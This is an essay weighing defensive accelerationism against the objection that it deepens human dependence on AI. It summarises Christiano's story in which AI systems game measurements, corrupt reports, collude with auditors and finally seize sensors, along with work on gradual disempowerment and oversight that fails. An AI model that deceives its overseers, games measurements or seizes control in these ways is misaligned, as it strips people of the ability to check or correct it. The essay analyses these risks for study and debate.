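# Defensive accelerationism and the objection that it deepens dependence on AI

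## What defensive accelerationism proposes and what it means to depend on AI

Defensive accelerationism, usually shortened to d/acc, is a program for steering the development of technology. Its supporters want to speed up inventions that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, and they want to do so without giving more power to governments, large companies or any other central authority. The name comes from Vitalik Buterin, who introduced it in an essay of November 2023. Buterin is the programmer who at 19 created Ethereum, which Fortune (2023) ranked second in value among the world's blockchains. (A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so that no single company controls it.)

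Critics object that much of the protection will have to come from AI, and that society may become unable to do without it. Eventually, nobody could run the defenses by hand, check that they work, or replace them. People would then have exchanged one weakness for another and moved partway toward what writers on AI call gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as they are replaced step by step, without a sudden takeover. How much the objection applies depends largely on the defense. An air filter keeps working without AI even if AI helped design it, but a chatbot that screens its owner's messages for fraud stops protecting them when it goes offline.

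### The case for easy defense

Buterin (2023) wrote *My techno-optimism* in answer to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose "techno-optimist manifesto" had appeared a month earlier. Andreessen wanted more enthusiasm for technology and more trust in markets to build it. Buterin shares the enthusiasm but argues that direction matters as well as speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead to the right direction. His evidence is mostly environmental. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved because decades of worry about the climate drew in engineers and public money. Buterin says new technology can fix the problems caused by earlier technology, but only when people set out to fix them.

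Buterin makes AI an exception to his general optimism because he thinks it might kill everyone. Even if it doesn't, it might remove a practical limit on rulers, who have always needed soldiers and informers who sometimes refuse to obey. OpenAI could serve more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin fears that similar automation would let a five-person board control a country. He therefore distrusts safety plans in which one well-meaning body builds powerful AI for everyone. He also ran social media polls asking whether people would prefer that a single group monopolize advanced AI or that everyone wait ten years for it. In all nine versions, the majority chose to wait. The samples were small and presumably leaned toward his readers, so the polls are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, but they do show that respondents had little trust in any of the proposed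 monopolists.

The "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and "differential". The last comes from differential technology development, an idea in the effective altruist literature that means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. The second half of the name plays on effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology in general to advance faster. In *d/acc*, a follow-up subtitled "one year later", Buterin (2025) summarizes the core idea as building technologies that shift the offense-defense balance, or how hard it is to protect something compared with attacking it, toward defense without handing more power to central authorities.

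Buterin uses geography to explain why those two aims belong together. He argues that small, free communities can survive without a protector where defense is easy. Mountains protected Switzerland, with its strong cantons and referendums, and the loosely governed peoples of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia. The Eurasian steppe, flat and open to any army on horseback, produced no such societies. When attack is easy, he argues, everyone fights everyone else until the strongest party takes charge, often by offering protection and then never leaving.

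He adds a second mechanism, which seems to me the more useful one for judging technologies.

Good defenses reduce the need for coercion. A more secure internet gives police less reason to invade privacy to catch hackers, faster vaccines give officials less reason to punish people who spread a disease, and better tools for spotting scams make disputes over censorship less intense.

The geographical argument is suggestive at best, since Buterin picks his cases and makes no systematic comparison. He supplies a counterexample himself when he says he wants defense like Switzerland's and "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". A castle made defense very easy, but only for its owner, so ease of defense cannot be enough. It also matters who can own, run and understand the defenses, and the same applies to a defense that only a handful of AI companies can operate.

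Buterin describes what goes wrong when people adopt only part of defensive accelerationism. Decentralized acceleration with no preference for defense leaves everyone exposed to catastrophe, or to a strongman who promises to prevent it. Centralized defense fails when the central authority is the source of the danger; he cites the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that Covid spreads through the air. A society that tries to defend itself by halting progress will fall behind whoever cheats, although he grants that restraint has worked for a time in some fields, such as nuclear weapons.

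### Four areas of defense

Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. In the world of atoms, he separates physical defense, at large scales, from biological defense, at small scales. In the world of bits, he separates cyber defense from information defense by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Protecting a digital wallet from a break-in is cyber defense, because everyone agrees on who the attacker is. Protecting people from a disputed claim about a politician is information defense, because reasonable people may not agree.

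In physical defense, he cares more about infrastructure that survives a shock than about missile shields. He says most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. He praises the satellite service Starlink for keeping Ukraine online during the Russian invasion, but a single company runs Starlink, which makes it an awkward example for a program about decentralization. In biology, he wants cleaner indoor air, germ-killing ultraviolet light, cheap tests, early warning and open-source vaccines that local factories can make. The goal is to have a vaccine available within a month of the start of an outbreak.

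His cyber defenses include secure chips in phones, browsers that wall applications off from the rest of the computer, and zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods for proving a fact without revealing the data behind it. For example, a person can prove that she is a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen she is. His favorite information defenses are Community Notes and prediction markets. Community Notes, a system on Twitter (now X), attaches a correction to a post when people from across the political spectrum approve of the correction. In prediction markets, people bet on future events, and the prices serve as forecasts. He suggests letting AIs trade in these markets to increase activity in the smaller ones.

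By 2025 Buterin had connected these areas to AI takeover. An AI might hack the world's computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another, and each route has a matching defense. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applies this argument to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and, in one branch, wipes out humanity in 2030. He objects that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same.

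In some fields the attacker may win no matter what anyone does, and d/acc would then fail for reasons unrelated to dependence on AI. Buterin grants that nuclear weapons favor the attacker and that many technologies are hard to classify as offensive or defensive, but he would refine the principle rather than abandon it. Smog and ozone loss did their harm slowly enough to leave decades for repairs, but an engineered plague might not. Buterin concedes that his biological defenses do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules), though he doubts that either would give an attacker a sudden and complete victory. Ishtiaque (2026), in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, reports his concern that advances in AI could weaken the cryptographic systems that protect digital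 assets and encrypted messages. He is still optimistic about computer security as a whole. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* quotes him calling it "naturally defense-favoring", provided that developers change how they build software, and notes that not everyone agrees.

### Tools rather than agents

One popular answer to the danger of a single all-powerful AI is to have many AIs under many owners, so that none dominates. Buterin calls this "polytheistic AI" and has two objections. The balance would probably not last, because the strongest AI could improve itself and pull ahead. If it did last, people would still live as pets, well kept and powerless, among far more capable minds. The second objection separates two problems that d/acc's supporters tend to conflate, because competition among AIs protects people from a single master but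 does not keep people in charge.

He instead wants AI to be a tool that a person directs throughout. In 2023 his example was drawing software. Most image generators took one instruction and did everything else, but he preferred programs in which the artist and the machine pass a draft back and forth. He applied the same idea to planning, where frequent human feedback gives people less reason to hand high-level decisions to the machine and so makes it less likely to do something nobody wanted. The 2025 essay calls this approach "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant piloted robots of Japanese comics. It also proposes making users of AI legally liable for the harm it does, so that they will want systems they can control.

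Buterin himself raises a difficulty with the preference for tools. In any competition, he says, a civilization whose people defer to machines will outperform one whose people insist on control. If so, everyone who does better without the preference will keep pushing against it. He proposes bringing people and machines closer together, first through brain-computer interfaces and eventually through some sort of merger. This solution relies heavily on technology far beyond what exists, and it offers little help to anyone deciding what to install in a hospital next year.

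### The assistants of 2042

The January 2025 essay contains a short scene set in 2042. News reports warn of a possible pandemic, and prediction markets give a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. Scientists identified the virus's genetic sequence the day before. Updates that let pocket air testers detect it are already out, and instructions for a vaccine that any modern medical facility can make should follow within weeks. Most people do nothing, because they trust the filters and ventilation in their buildings.

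The central character has an immune condition and is more careful. This person's assistant, an open-source AI that runs locally, combines air-tester readings with carbon dioxide data to recommend only the safest restaurants and events. Thousands of people contribute the readings under cryptographic protection. Anyone who hesitates to contribute can have other personal AIs verify formal proofs that the protection works. Two months later the disease is gone. Filtering had already reduced its spread, so it was enough for about 60% of people to put on masks when a tester beeped and stay home when they tested positive.

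No official gives an order in this story and no company owns the assistant, but machines now decide, instead of people, where it is safe to go and whether a piece of privacy technology deserves trust. This dependence is fairly mild, because most of the characters would hardly be affected if every assistant failed at once. The filters and testers would keep working, and the careful person could look at the readings or stay home. Even the proof checking may not need an AI, since a small conventional program can check a finished formal proof.

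Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* contains a harder case. To resist an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion, he wants each person to have a local AI "explicitly loyal to them", almost as intelligent as the persuader, to analyze what the persuader says. People who need this analyzer cannot judge its advice unaided, so they have to trust its loyalty for as long as the threat lasts. He also says that physical security should lie with local authorities, "whether human or AI", as long as one dominant AI does not control them all. He ends with the worry that humanity's survival might come to depend on "the continued alignment of one single superintelligent mind", meaning that its goals keep matching what people want. He says much less about survival that depends on many such minds.

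In February 2026, Buterin both proposed new roles for AI and warned against making it too autonomous. 林田's Japanese article *イーサリアム創設者ブテリン氏、仮想通貨とAIの統合論を公表* reports his proposal to use local AI models to audit contracts and verify transactions, making up for the limits of human checking. Coinspeaker describes another part of his vision, in which bots pay other bots, post deposits and settle disputes with no central intermediary. But that month he also criticized a developer who had presented an autonomous agent, and ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes his warning against "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs. The auditing proposal is perhaps compatible with that warning, because a person receives the model's findings and then decides. It is harder to see how an economy of bots that hire one another keeps the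 distance short.

### Building, running and supplying

"Depending on AI" covers at least three situations, and the objection to d/acc has a different force in each.

In build-time use, AI helps to design or make a defense that then works without it. Buterin's example is a developer whose AI tools find the bugs in a program before its release. The finished program contains no AI and would stay just as secure if the tools vanished. In run-time use, the defense works only while an AI keeps making judgments, as with the loyal analyzer. These labels are adapted from programming and are not Buterin's. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. A vaccine works in the body without AI, but if every new virus calls for a new vaccine and only an AI can design one in time, a society that needs new vaccines often enough depends on AI almost as much as one that uses AI to run its defenses.

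Provider dependence is reliance on the particular company or state that supplies the AI. Buterin worries about this kind of dependence most often. He warns that governments could "get lazy and all depend on Palantir", an American company that sells them data-analysis software. In 2023 he borrowed the term "weaponized interdependence" to describe how operators of digital choke points spy on people or shut them out. His latest essay, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), returns to this concern. It argues against Plan C, a strategy under which the more responsible AI companies would race to build dangerous AI before anyone else and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in his argument. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) lists his preferred alternatives, including wider defensive capacity and broader access to open-weight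 AI models, which anyone can download and run.

Open models are a remedy for dependence on a provider, because a city that runs its own copy doesn't have to worry about a provider cutting it off. But if nobody in the city could do the work without the model, the city still depends on AI itself, no matter how many providers compete to supply it.

Four questions help to place any particular defense.

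1. Does it work with the AI switched off, and for how long? A filter lasts until it clogs, and a secure program until someone changes it or finds a flaw that the tools missed. A message screener stops at once, and then everything turns on whether there is a fallback, some way to carry on, perhaps less well, without the AI.

2. Can people check it without trusting the AI that made it? Doctors can test a vaccine in a trial whoever designed it. Sometimes people can check a sample. In a scheme of Buterin's for funding public projects, human jurors judge a small random selection of questions, competing AI models answer all of them, and the models that agree best with the jurors count for most. That works only where the jurors can tell a good answer from a bad one.

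3. Can people repair and adapt it without AI? Attackers change their methods, so a defense that runs unaided today may need rebuilding next year, by engineers who still know how.

4. How many independent suppliers are there? Ten products that all use one company's model amount to a single supplier.

Buterin and Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction author, disagree somewhat on the last question. Naam thinks that competition among closed models already makes a monopoly less likely and that open models help further. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, hopes that people will "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs", and says he would reconsider if he came to believe that one model by itself could threaten extinction. Buterin shares the hope but is less confident that the competition will last. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice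 and produces a podcast, he explained that if two AIs both double in power every year, one that starts 20% ahead stays 20% ahead. But if growth is faster than exponential, so that the stronger AI also improves at a higher percentage rate, the lead itself grows, and a single large breakthrough could put one developer too far ahead to catch. He drew a similar lesson, on a smaller scale, from Ethereum, where the share of the network running the most popular software, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45% because people worked deliberately to reduce it.

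## The objection that only machines will be able to defend against machines

Competition among suppliers of AI protection helps little if customers can't tell whether any of the products work. In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published a short story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, about a society that gets into this position through a series of sensible decisions. He did not offer the story as a forecast. In it, people handle AI more competently than he expects, the technical problems are somewhat harder, and the outcome is worse.

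"Outer" refers to the goal that engineers set. In the story, they train AI systems by scoring results, and the systems learn to produce whatever people will approve of when they look back. That is close to producing good results, but the difference causes the trouble.

### A society that takes every precaution

The story opens with a boom in which AI runs factories, warehouses and investment funds. Defense contractors use it to design drones, and the Pentagon uses it to decide which ones to buy. Officials expect automated systems to manage the drones in battle, because people won't be able to follow what is going on. These officials have little idea what a war would now look like, but they want the boom to go faster because they think that falling even a few years behind China could make the United States irrelevant.

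Gradually, people stop understanding details such as why one robot design is better than another, or what would happen if two sides tried to shoot down billions of each other's drones. They start to judge by results instead, such as growing investments, products that sell, and elaborate war games in which American cities stay safe. This is reasonable, and most patients judge their medicines the same way.

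Some reported results turn out to be false. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt its outgoing communications to make everything look fine. The drones had learned to protect the city's reported condition, which until then had closely matched its actual condition.

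Engineers fix these problems without much difficulty. They penalize a system when a fraud comes to light later, check on the city by satellite, and audit the auditors. If someone tampers with one camera, a hundred others will show it. The systems then learn to optimize for the later, more careful verdict. But engineers can only reward what somebody eventually measures, so the systems still optimize for the measurements, even though each repair makes those measurements harder to fool.

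The next step matters most for d/acc. Drones become able to do harm that nobody can trace to a legal owner, so every city has to install automated defenses. No responsible mayor could refuse, because drones would steal, kidnap and extort in an undefended city. Governments later find a better answer, a set of rules, cameras and records that makes attacks traceable, so that somebody always pays for the damage. Hardly anyone understands how this arrangement works, and people judge it a success only because the attacks don't happen.

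For a while, watchdog systems can still explain why a development is dangerous, and people act on the warnings. Later the explanations become too hard to follow. Ordinary AI auditors report that all is well. Auditors trained to be more suspicious always report a problem but can never demonstrate it in a way people would understand. Inspectors take a factory apart and find parts whose purpose they can't identify, so they have to ask another AI whether the factory makes widgets or weapons. At this stage nothing terrible has happened yet, but people can no longer judge whether they are protected. Christiano doesn't say when this change happens, and the people in the story couldn't tell.

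The scenario ends with the machines seizing the sensors and data centers, making the records show that everything is going perfectly, and stopping or killing anyone who interferes. The objection to d/acc doesn't require this ending, because people depend completely on the machines well before it and would still do so if the machines behaved well forever.

### What staying "in the loop" would take

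For much of the story, people could still shut everything down while experts worked out what was going on, but countries would have had to do it together. A country that stopped while its rivals continued would lose its military standing, and its leaders could see this in their own systems' forecasts.

In the comments, a reader asked Christiano how the story bears on treachery, meaning AI that deliberately turns on its users. He replied that society will deploy many systems to prevent treachery, and that if people could stay "in the loop" well enough to survive the events of the story, they would also be in the loop in roughly the sense needed to avoid treachery. To be in the loop in this sense, a person has to be able to understand, with whatever help AI can give her, why a plan is dangerous, so clicking "approve" on plans she can't follow is not enough.

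Another reader wondered why some of the security AIs wouldn't blow the whistle. Christiano agreed that they would if they could make their case in terms people understood. His story therefore works only if the plans don't look clearly bad even after someone has pointed out every catch, perhaps because they involve interactions between computer systems that no human can work out and that take too much computing power to simulate. That is a demanding condition, and Christiano himself thought it more likely that AI would have time to help solve the problem before events became so incomprehensible. He also thought that an international agreement to stop, negotiated with the help of AI, was feasible and might be the easiest way out.

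So the story shows that a careful society could lose the ability to check its defenses, but it gives no strong reason to think this will happen. It also leaves open whether AI tools for explaining things to people will improve as quickly as the things they have to explain.

### Why institutions look after people

In Christiano's scenario, machines do harm because they pursue slightly the wrong goals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that remains even if every AI follows its instructions. The paper gives two reasons why governments, markets and cultures serve people as well as they do. The first is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that the systems need people. A government that depends on workers, taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably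 content, whatever its leaders would prefer.

Their main evidence that the need matters comes from states that live on oil revenue. Such governments can do without their citizens' taxes and tend to be less accountable to the public. Oil states differ from others in many ways besides their income, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it does at least show that a government can become less accountable without AI.

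Competition then removes the need for human involvement. Buterin concedes that people who insist on control will lose out to those who defer to machines, and Kulveit and colleagues expect this competitive pressure to act on both firms and states. The process can start before machines can do the work. When people expect AI to take over a task, employers stop training workers for it and students stop learning it, which makes the takeover harder to avoid. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". They also argue that problems in one area spread to others, since companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence politics and public opinion.

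Security is one of the critics' examples. Police forces, intelligence services and armies tie a government to its people in two ways. If the government does too much harm to the population it recruits from, its forces may overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance weaken both restraints, and a government able to predict unrest could stop a protest before it had any effect. Buterin, the founder of d/acc, has much the same fear. He lists "irreversible human disempowerment", alongside outright doom, among the possible results of superintelligent AI, and his point about rulers who need soldiers is nearly the same argument. He and the critics disagree less about the danger than about whether d/acc makes it worse.

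Several later works apply the argument more fully to defense. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes how AI sets the pace of work, more AI becomes necessary to keep up, and people lose the skills to take back command. Once armies rely on AI, removing it would endanger the country, so governments are in effect forced to keep it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, include gradual disempowerment among the dangers that arms control should address. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers perhaps the most useful test, which is whether people could actually reverse the decision to delegate. An organization may have the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, yet be unable to do so in practice because it has nothing to put in its place.

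None of these works is about d/acc, so applying them to it takes an extra step. A public health agency today needs nurses, laboratory staff and a cooperative public, so it has reason to keep their goodwill. If AI detected outbreaks, designed the response and ran the laboratories, the agency would need that goodwill much less. This seems a fair extension of Kulveit and colleagues' argument about armies, but it works poorly for defenses that people own themselves. A family with an air filter at home doesn't depend on an agency's incentives for that protection. D/acc's emphasis on decentralization therefore avoids part of this problem, because there may be no central protector to lose interest in the people it protects.

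Decentralization leaves another part of the objection unanswered. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to correct another can shift the burden rather than remove it. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, people no longer have to worry about the labor market, but they have to worry much more about the state. By extension, a person who uses a trusted AI to guard against hostile ones has shifted the burden onto that AI, even if she owns it.

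### The objection as a list of premises

No single text states the whole objection to d/acc. Put together from these sources, it goes roughly as follows.

1. AI will make some attacks too fast, too numerous or too subtle for people to stop without AI of their own.

2. Cities, companies and states that adopt AI defenses will do better than those that refuse, and those that supervise their defenses less will do better still.

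3. As the defenses become more complicated, people will be able to judge them only by measurements that other AI systems collect and interpret.

4. People will lose the skills, staff and equipment that they would need to manage without AI.

5. Institutions protect people partly because they need them, and will do so less reliably when they don't.

6. People who cannot judge, replace or bargain with whatever protects them have lost much of their control over the future, even if they are safe.

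7. D/acc speeds up defenses that have these effects.

Therefore d/acc, although it aims to spread power, moves society toward gradual disempowerment.

The premise about attacks comes from Christiano's drone example. In the comments, he made the point more generally, saying that spotting a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. If so, people would need something like Buterin's loyal analyzer. The premise about competition comes from Kulveit and colleagues, but the part about supervision owes more to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he proposes adding it to their argument as an explicit assumption, because he thinks some readers wrongly assume that whoever owns an AI will also control it. The premise about judgment comes from Christiano. The one about lost skills appears in both *Gradual Disempowerment* and *How Could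 AI Eliminate Humanity?*, and the one about institutions comes from Kulveit and colleagues.

Six of the seven premises are empirical, though researchers can't test all of them yet. They can already measure whether people lose a skill when software takes over, and whether AI attackers act faster than human defenders can respond. Historians can study whether institutions neglect people they don't need, but only through imperfect parallels. The premise that people will lose the ability to judge their defenses is a prediction about systems that mostly don't exist. The premise about control rests on a view of what matters. Someone who cares only about staying alive and comfortable could accept the other six and see no loss.

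The last premise turns a general worry about AI into an objection to d/acc, and it is also the easiest to attack. It is plausible for a personal AI that screens messages but plainly false for a face mask. A supporter of d/acc could accept the other six premises and choose defenses they don't apply to. The objection is much stronger if such defenses are too few or too weak to stop the attacks that matter.

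### The comparison with electricity and medicine

One reply is that people already depend on things they don't understand. Few residents of a city could restart its power station or explain how their antibiotics work. Most would be in serious trouble without electricity or antibiotics, but few people conclude from this that electrification was a mistake.

Christiano met a version of this reply during his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023). He described a world in which AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, enforce the law and would fight any war. An audience member asked whether people weren't already in that position, since a large part of humanity would die if the power grid failed. Christiano thought this plausible. He added that the failure of every car might be enough to kill everyone, and that such claims weren't very striking. He also said his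 optimistic futures include the same reliance on AI, with good systems keeping bad ones in check. In his view, AI systems that could collectively take over are dangerous only if they might want to.

If the objection were only that people would suffer when the AI stopped, it would apply equally to electricity, and the sensible response would be to arrange a backup, like a generator for a power cut. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself compares AI to power grids, arguing that both become too disruptive to switch off.

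But an AI defense, unlike a power grid, has to decide whether a message is a fraud or an approaching drone is hostile, and it may decide badly in ways that nobody foresaw. Even the automatic equipment that balances a grid's supply and demand works toward a target that engineers chose and can check. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments by Rivera and colleagues, who put five language models in charge of imaginary countries and let them choose actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five showed some tendency to escalate, sometimes suddenly, although they chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones. The models, which included GPT-4, are now old, and imaginary wars are a poor guide to how a carefully designed defense would behave, but electrical equipment doesn't make choices that need this kind of testing.

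It is less clear that AI systems have interests as a person or a company does, but the objection doesn't strictly require them to. The drones in Christiano's war game gave up the city because their training had rewarded only good reports, not because they had a grudge against it. Unlike a power grid, an AI system can make its reports about itself look better while it is failing.

Most people don't know what goes on inside an Amazon warehouse, as Christiano pointed out in the talk, but somebody does. In the world he imagines, no human understands the systems people depend on. Medicines are a closer comparison, since a trial can show that a drug works even when nobody knows how. A defense against intelligent attackers is harder to test this way, because they will respond to it and a trial can't include tactics that nobody has invented.

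The electrical grid also needs engineers to maintain it, and they can go on strike or refuse to cut off a neighborhood. In the terms of *Gradual Disempowerment*, people came to depend on electricity, but the system that supplied it still depended on them, which would not be true of a fully automated defense.

The comparison shows that relying on technology is not bad in itself. It also gives good support to defenses that, like a grid or a drug, have a fixed job that people can inspect or test, but much less to defenses that must continually make judgments.

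### Whether aligned AI should take over

A bolder reply accepts that people would give up control to AI but denies that they would be worse off. Tom Davidson makes it in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that he describes as very rough. He says that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that AI that really shared their aims could run things better. It could even increase their effective control, because more of what they wanted would happen. He thinks that refusing to hand over to such an AI "could be a grave mistake". A mayor who can't tell a hostile drone from a delivery drone doesn't help residents by insisting on making the decision.

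*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, supports part of this. It holds that deferring to an AI disempowers people when it distorts their picture of reality or leads them to judgments that aren't really theirs, but that deference is not in itself harmful or a sign that they have lost power. By this standard, a person could leave her security entirely to an AI without losing power, as long as it told her the truth and acted on her values.

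Davidson also doubts that everyone would lose power. He thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either involve misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. Truthful AI advisers would tell these people if they were about to lose control, and they would have strong reason to cooperate to prevent it. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

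If Davidson is right, the argument rather favors d/acc, because the main danger would be a few people controlling everyone's defenses, which Buterin designed d/acc to prevent.

Kulveit answered in the comments by asking whom the AI would be aligned to. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, he argued, officials will end up approving whatever the systems recommend, and no human will hold much real power. If the systems serve the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship. He added that formal authority can outlast real power. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king has very little say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their power because Parliament fought a war and beheaded a king, not through slow drift. If that is the right precedent, people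 might notice that they were losing power and resist.

Kulveit's question has a clear answer for Buterin's local assistant, which is supposed to serve its owner. One of Kulveit's co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment* suggested in the same discussion that well-aligned AI might exist and still lose out to less careful systems that perform better, because competition rewards performance. Davidson's reply depends on the AI being aligned, and the people who would most need an aligned protector are also the least able to check that they have one.

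### Correcting problems as they appear

Davidson also suggests that society could deal with gradual disempowerment once it begins. A coup or a sudden AI takeover might leave no time to respond, but gradual disempowerment is slower by definition. By the time it has begun, people will understand it far better than they do now and will have powerful AI to help them. He adds that half-aligned AI may soon become better aligned. Developers could set millions of AIs to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person. If these AIs were reasonably trustworthy, they would make later AIs more trustworthy, and those would in turn improve the next ones.

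This is a serious reply, and societies have handled most technologies this way. But the people in Christiano's story also respond to problems as they appear. They correct the fraud, the false audit and the treacherous drones as each comes to light, but this works only for faults they can see, so the ones they can't see remain after every correction.

Mowshowitz argues that humanity could pass a point of no return well before anyone suffers visible harm. He quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who thought that human extinction was probably 10 to 20 years off but that an irrecoverable loss of control might come within one to five. Those are guesses, and nobody knows how to recognize such a point. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend, which is that people can reverse a decision if they have kept independent fallbacks, human experts and a tested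 way of switching over. These all need attention before anything goes wrong. A city that plans to fix its automated defenses when they fail should probably find out now whether anyone could run the city without them for a week.

Davidson tried to construct the best case against his own view and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, people come to prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop selling truthful AI because it makes them look bad, and warnings sound like political attacks. Rival governments can't agree to stop because neither will let the other's AI inspect its own. He still thought this outcome unlikely, partly because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it and might therefore be truthful elsewhere too. D/acc could help keep truthful AI available, since its supporters want open models and verification tools, which would make it harder for a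 few companies to withdraw it.

### The cost of refusing

The most practical reply is that going without automated defenses is worse, because people who are dead or under occupation have no control over the future either. If hostile drones come, a city that rejected automated defenses will lose the independence it was trying to keep. The same goes for a hospital attacked by AI hackers or a country facing an automated army.

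This reply is compatible with the objection, because critics also expect dependence on the grounds that only AI can stop some attacks and that those who refuse it will lose. If both sides are right, society must either depend on AI or remain exposed to those attacks. The case for accepting dependence is stronger the larger the threat is and the fewer other defenses there are.

The threat may be smaller than claimed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people choose to use AI in decisions about war, often because they believe the other side is doing the same. The companies that sell the systems may have exaggerated the danger, and the "race" may be partly rhetoric. The danger could still be real, and a government that wrongly dismissed it could suffer serious harm. But given these doubts, buyers should ask for evidence of a particular attack that people and simpler tools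 can't handle.

Mowshowitz is skeptical of the usual compromise, in which AI does the work and a human approves each important decision. The human will know that she understands less than the machine, that she is the slowest part of the process, and that her employer may replace her if she argues. Kulveit and colleagues are a little more hopeful about rules that require human oversight, but expect them to be stopgaps. The more such a rule costs to follow, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and a country that obeys it may fall behind one that doesn't.

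That leaves the option of reducing the attacks instead of matching them, so that nobody needs such elaborate protection. Countries have done this with treaties that limited nuclear weapons, but they could check that the other side complied. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet-designed missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from the outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Inspectors have no comparable instrument for finding out what an AI system will do.

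## The CrowdStrike outage and studies of lost human skill

The objection to d/acc assumes that people won't be able to take over when an automated defense fails. A failure that AI did not cause has already tested part of this assumption. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. After a great deal of manual work, nearly all of them were running again within ten days.

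### How a security program stopped the computers it protected

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on each customer's computer. The sensor monitors other programs and blocks behavior that looks like an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor almost everything and attackers have trouble switching it off. This part also starts early in booting to catch malicious programs that start before ordinary software does.

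According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the sensor detects attacks both with AI models and by comparing the computer's activity with patterns written by CrowdStrike's engineers. The company changes the models only when it releases a new version of the sensor, but it sends out new patterns every day. The faulty update contained such patterns and did not involve the AI models.

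In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a type of pattern for spotting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. Patterns of this type were defined to examine 21 pieces of information, but the sensor supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the test patterns and the first few real ones accepted anything in the twenty-first place, so the sensor never had to look there. On 19 July, a new pattern required the twenty-first item. CrowdStrike's checking software approved the pattern because the software was also written for 21 items. The sensors then tried to read the missing item and read past the end of the list into other memory. In an ordinary program, this mistake usually crashes only that program, but in the kernel it crashes all of Windows.

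Engineers withdrew the pattern after 78 minutes, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Macs and Linux machines were unaffected, as were Windows computers that were offline during that time. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organizations that run critical services. These included federal agencies, one of which helps protect the government's own networks.

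At a congressional hearing that September, the committee's chairman asked whether an AI or a person had decided to launch the update. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, answered that "AI was not responsible for making any decision in that process." The House Homeland Security Committee's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024) also records him saying that the company had sent the update to all customers in one session and routinely released 10 to 12 such updates a day.

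The outage was therefore a failure of ordinary defensive software and is not evidence of whether AI makes good security decisions. It does illustrate dependence on a provider, because thousands of otherwise unrelated organizations had let one company change something in the core of their computers at any hour without asking them.

### Repair by hand

Withdrawing the pattern didn't help computers that crashed before they could download the corrected file. CrowdStrike advised customers to restart these machines, preferably with a network cable plugged in, because a wired computer gets online sooner and might download the file in time. If that failed, somebody had to start the machine in safe mode, a stripped-down form of Windows, and delete the bad file.

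Another security measure, drive encryption, complicated the repair. Many organizations use Microsoft's BitLocker, and TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* describes administrators who needed a recovery key before they could reach the file they had to delete. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers and published a recovery program, described in its *New recovery tool to help with CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows devices*. An administrator could start the program from separate boot media, and it automated most of the repair, though someone might still have to type in the key.

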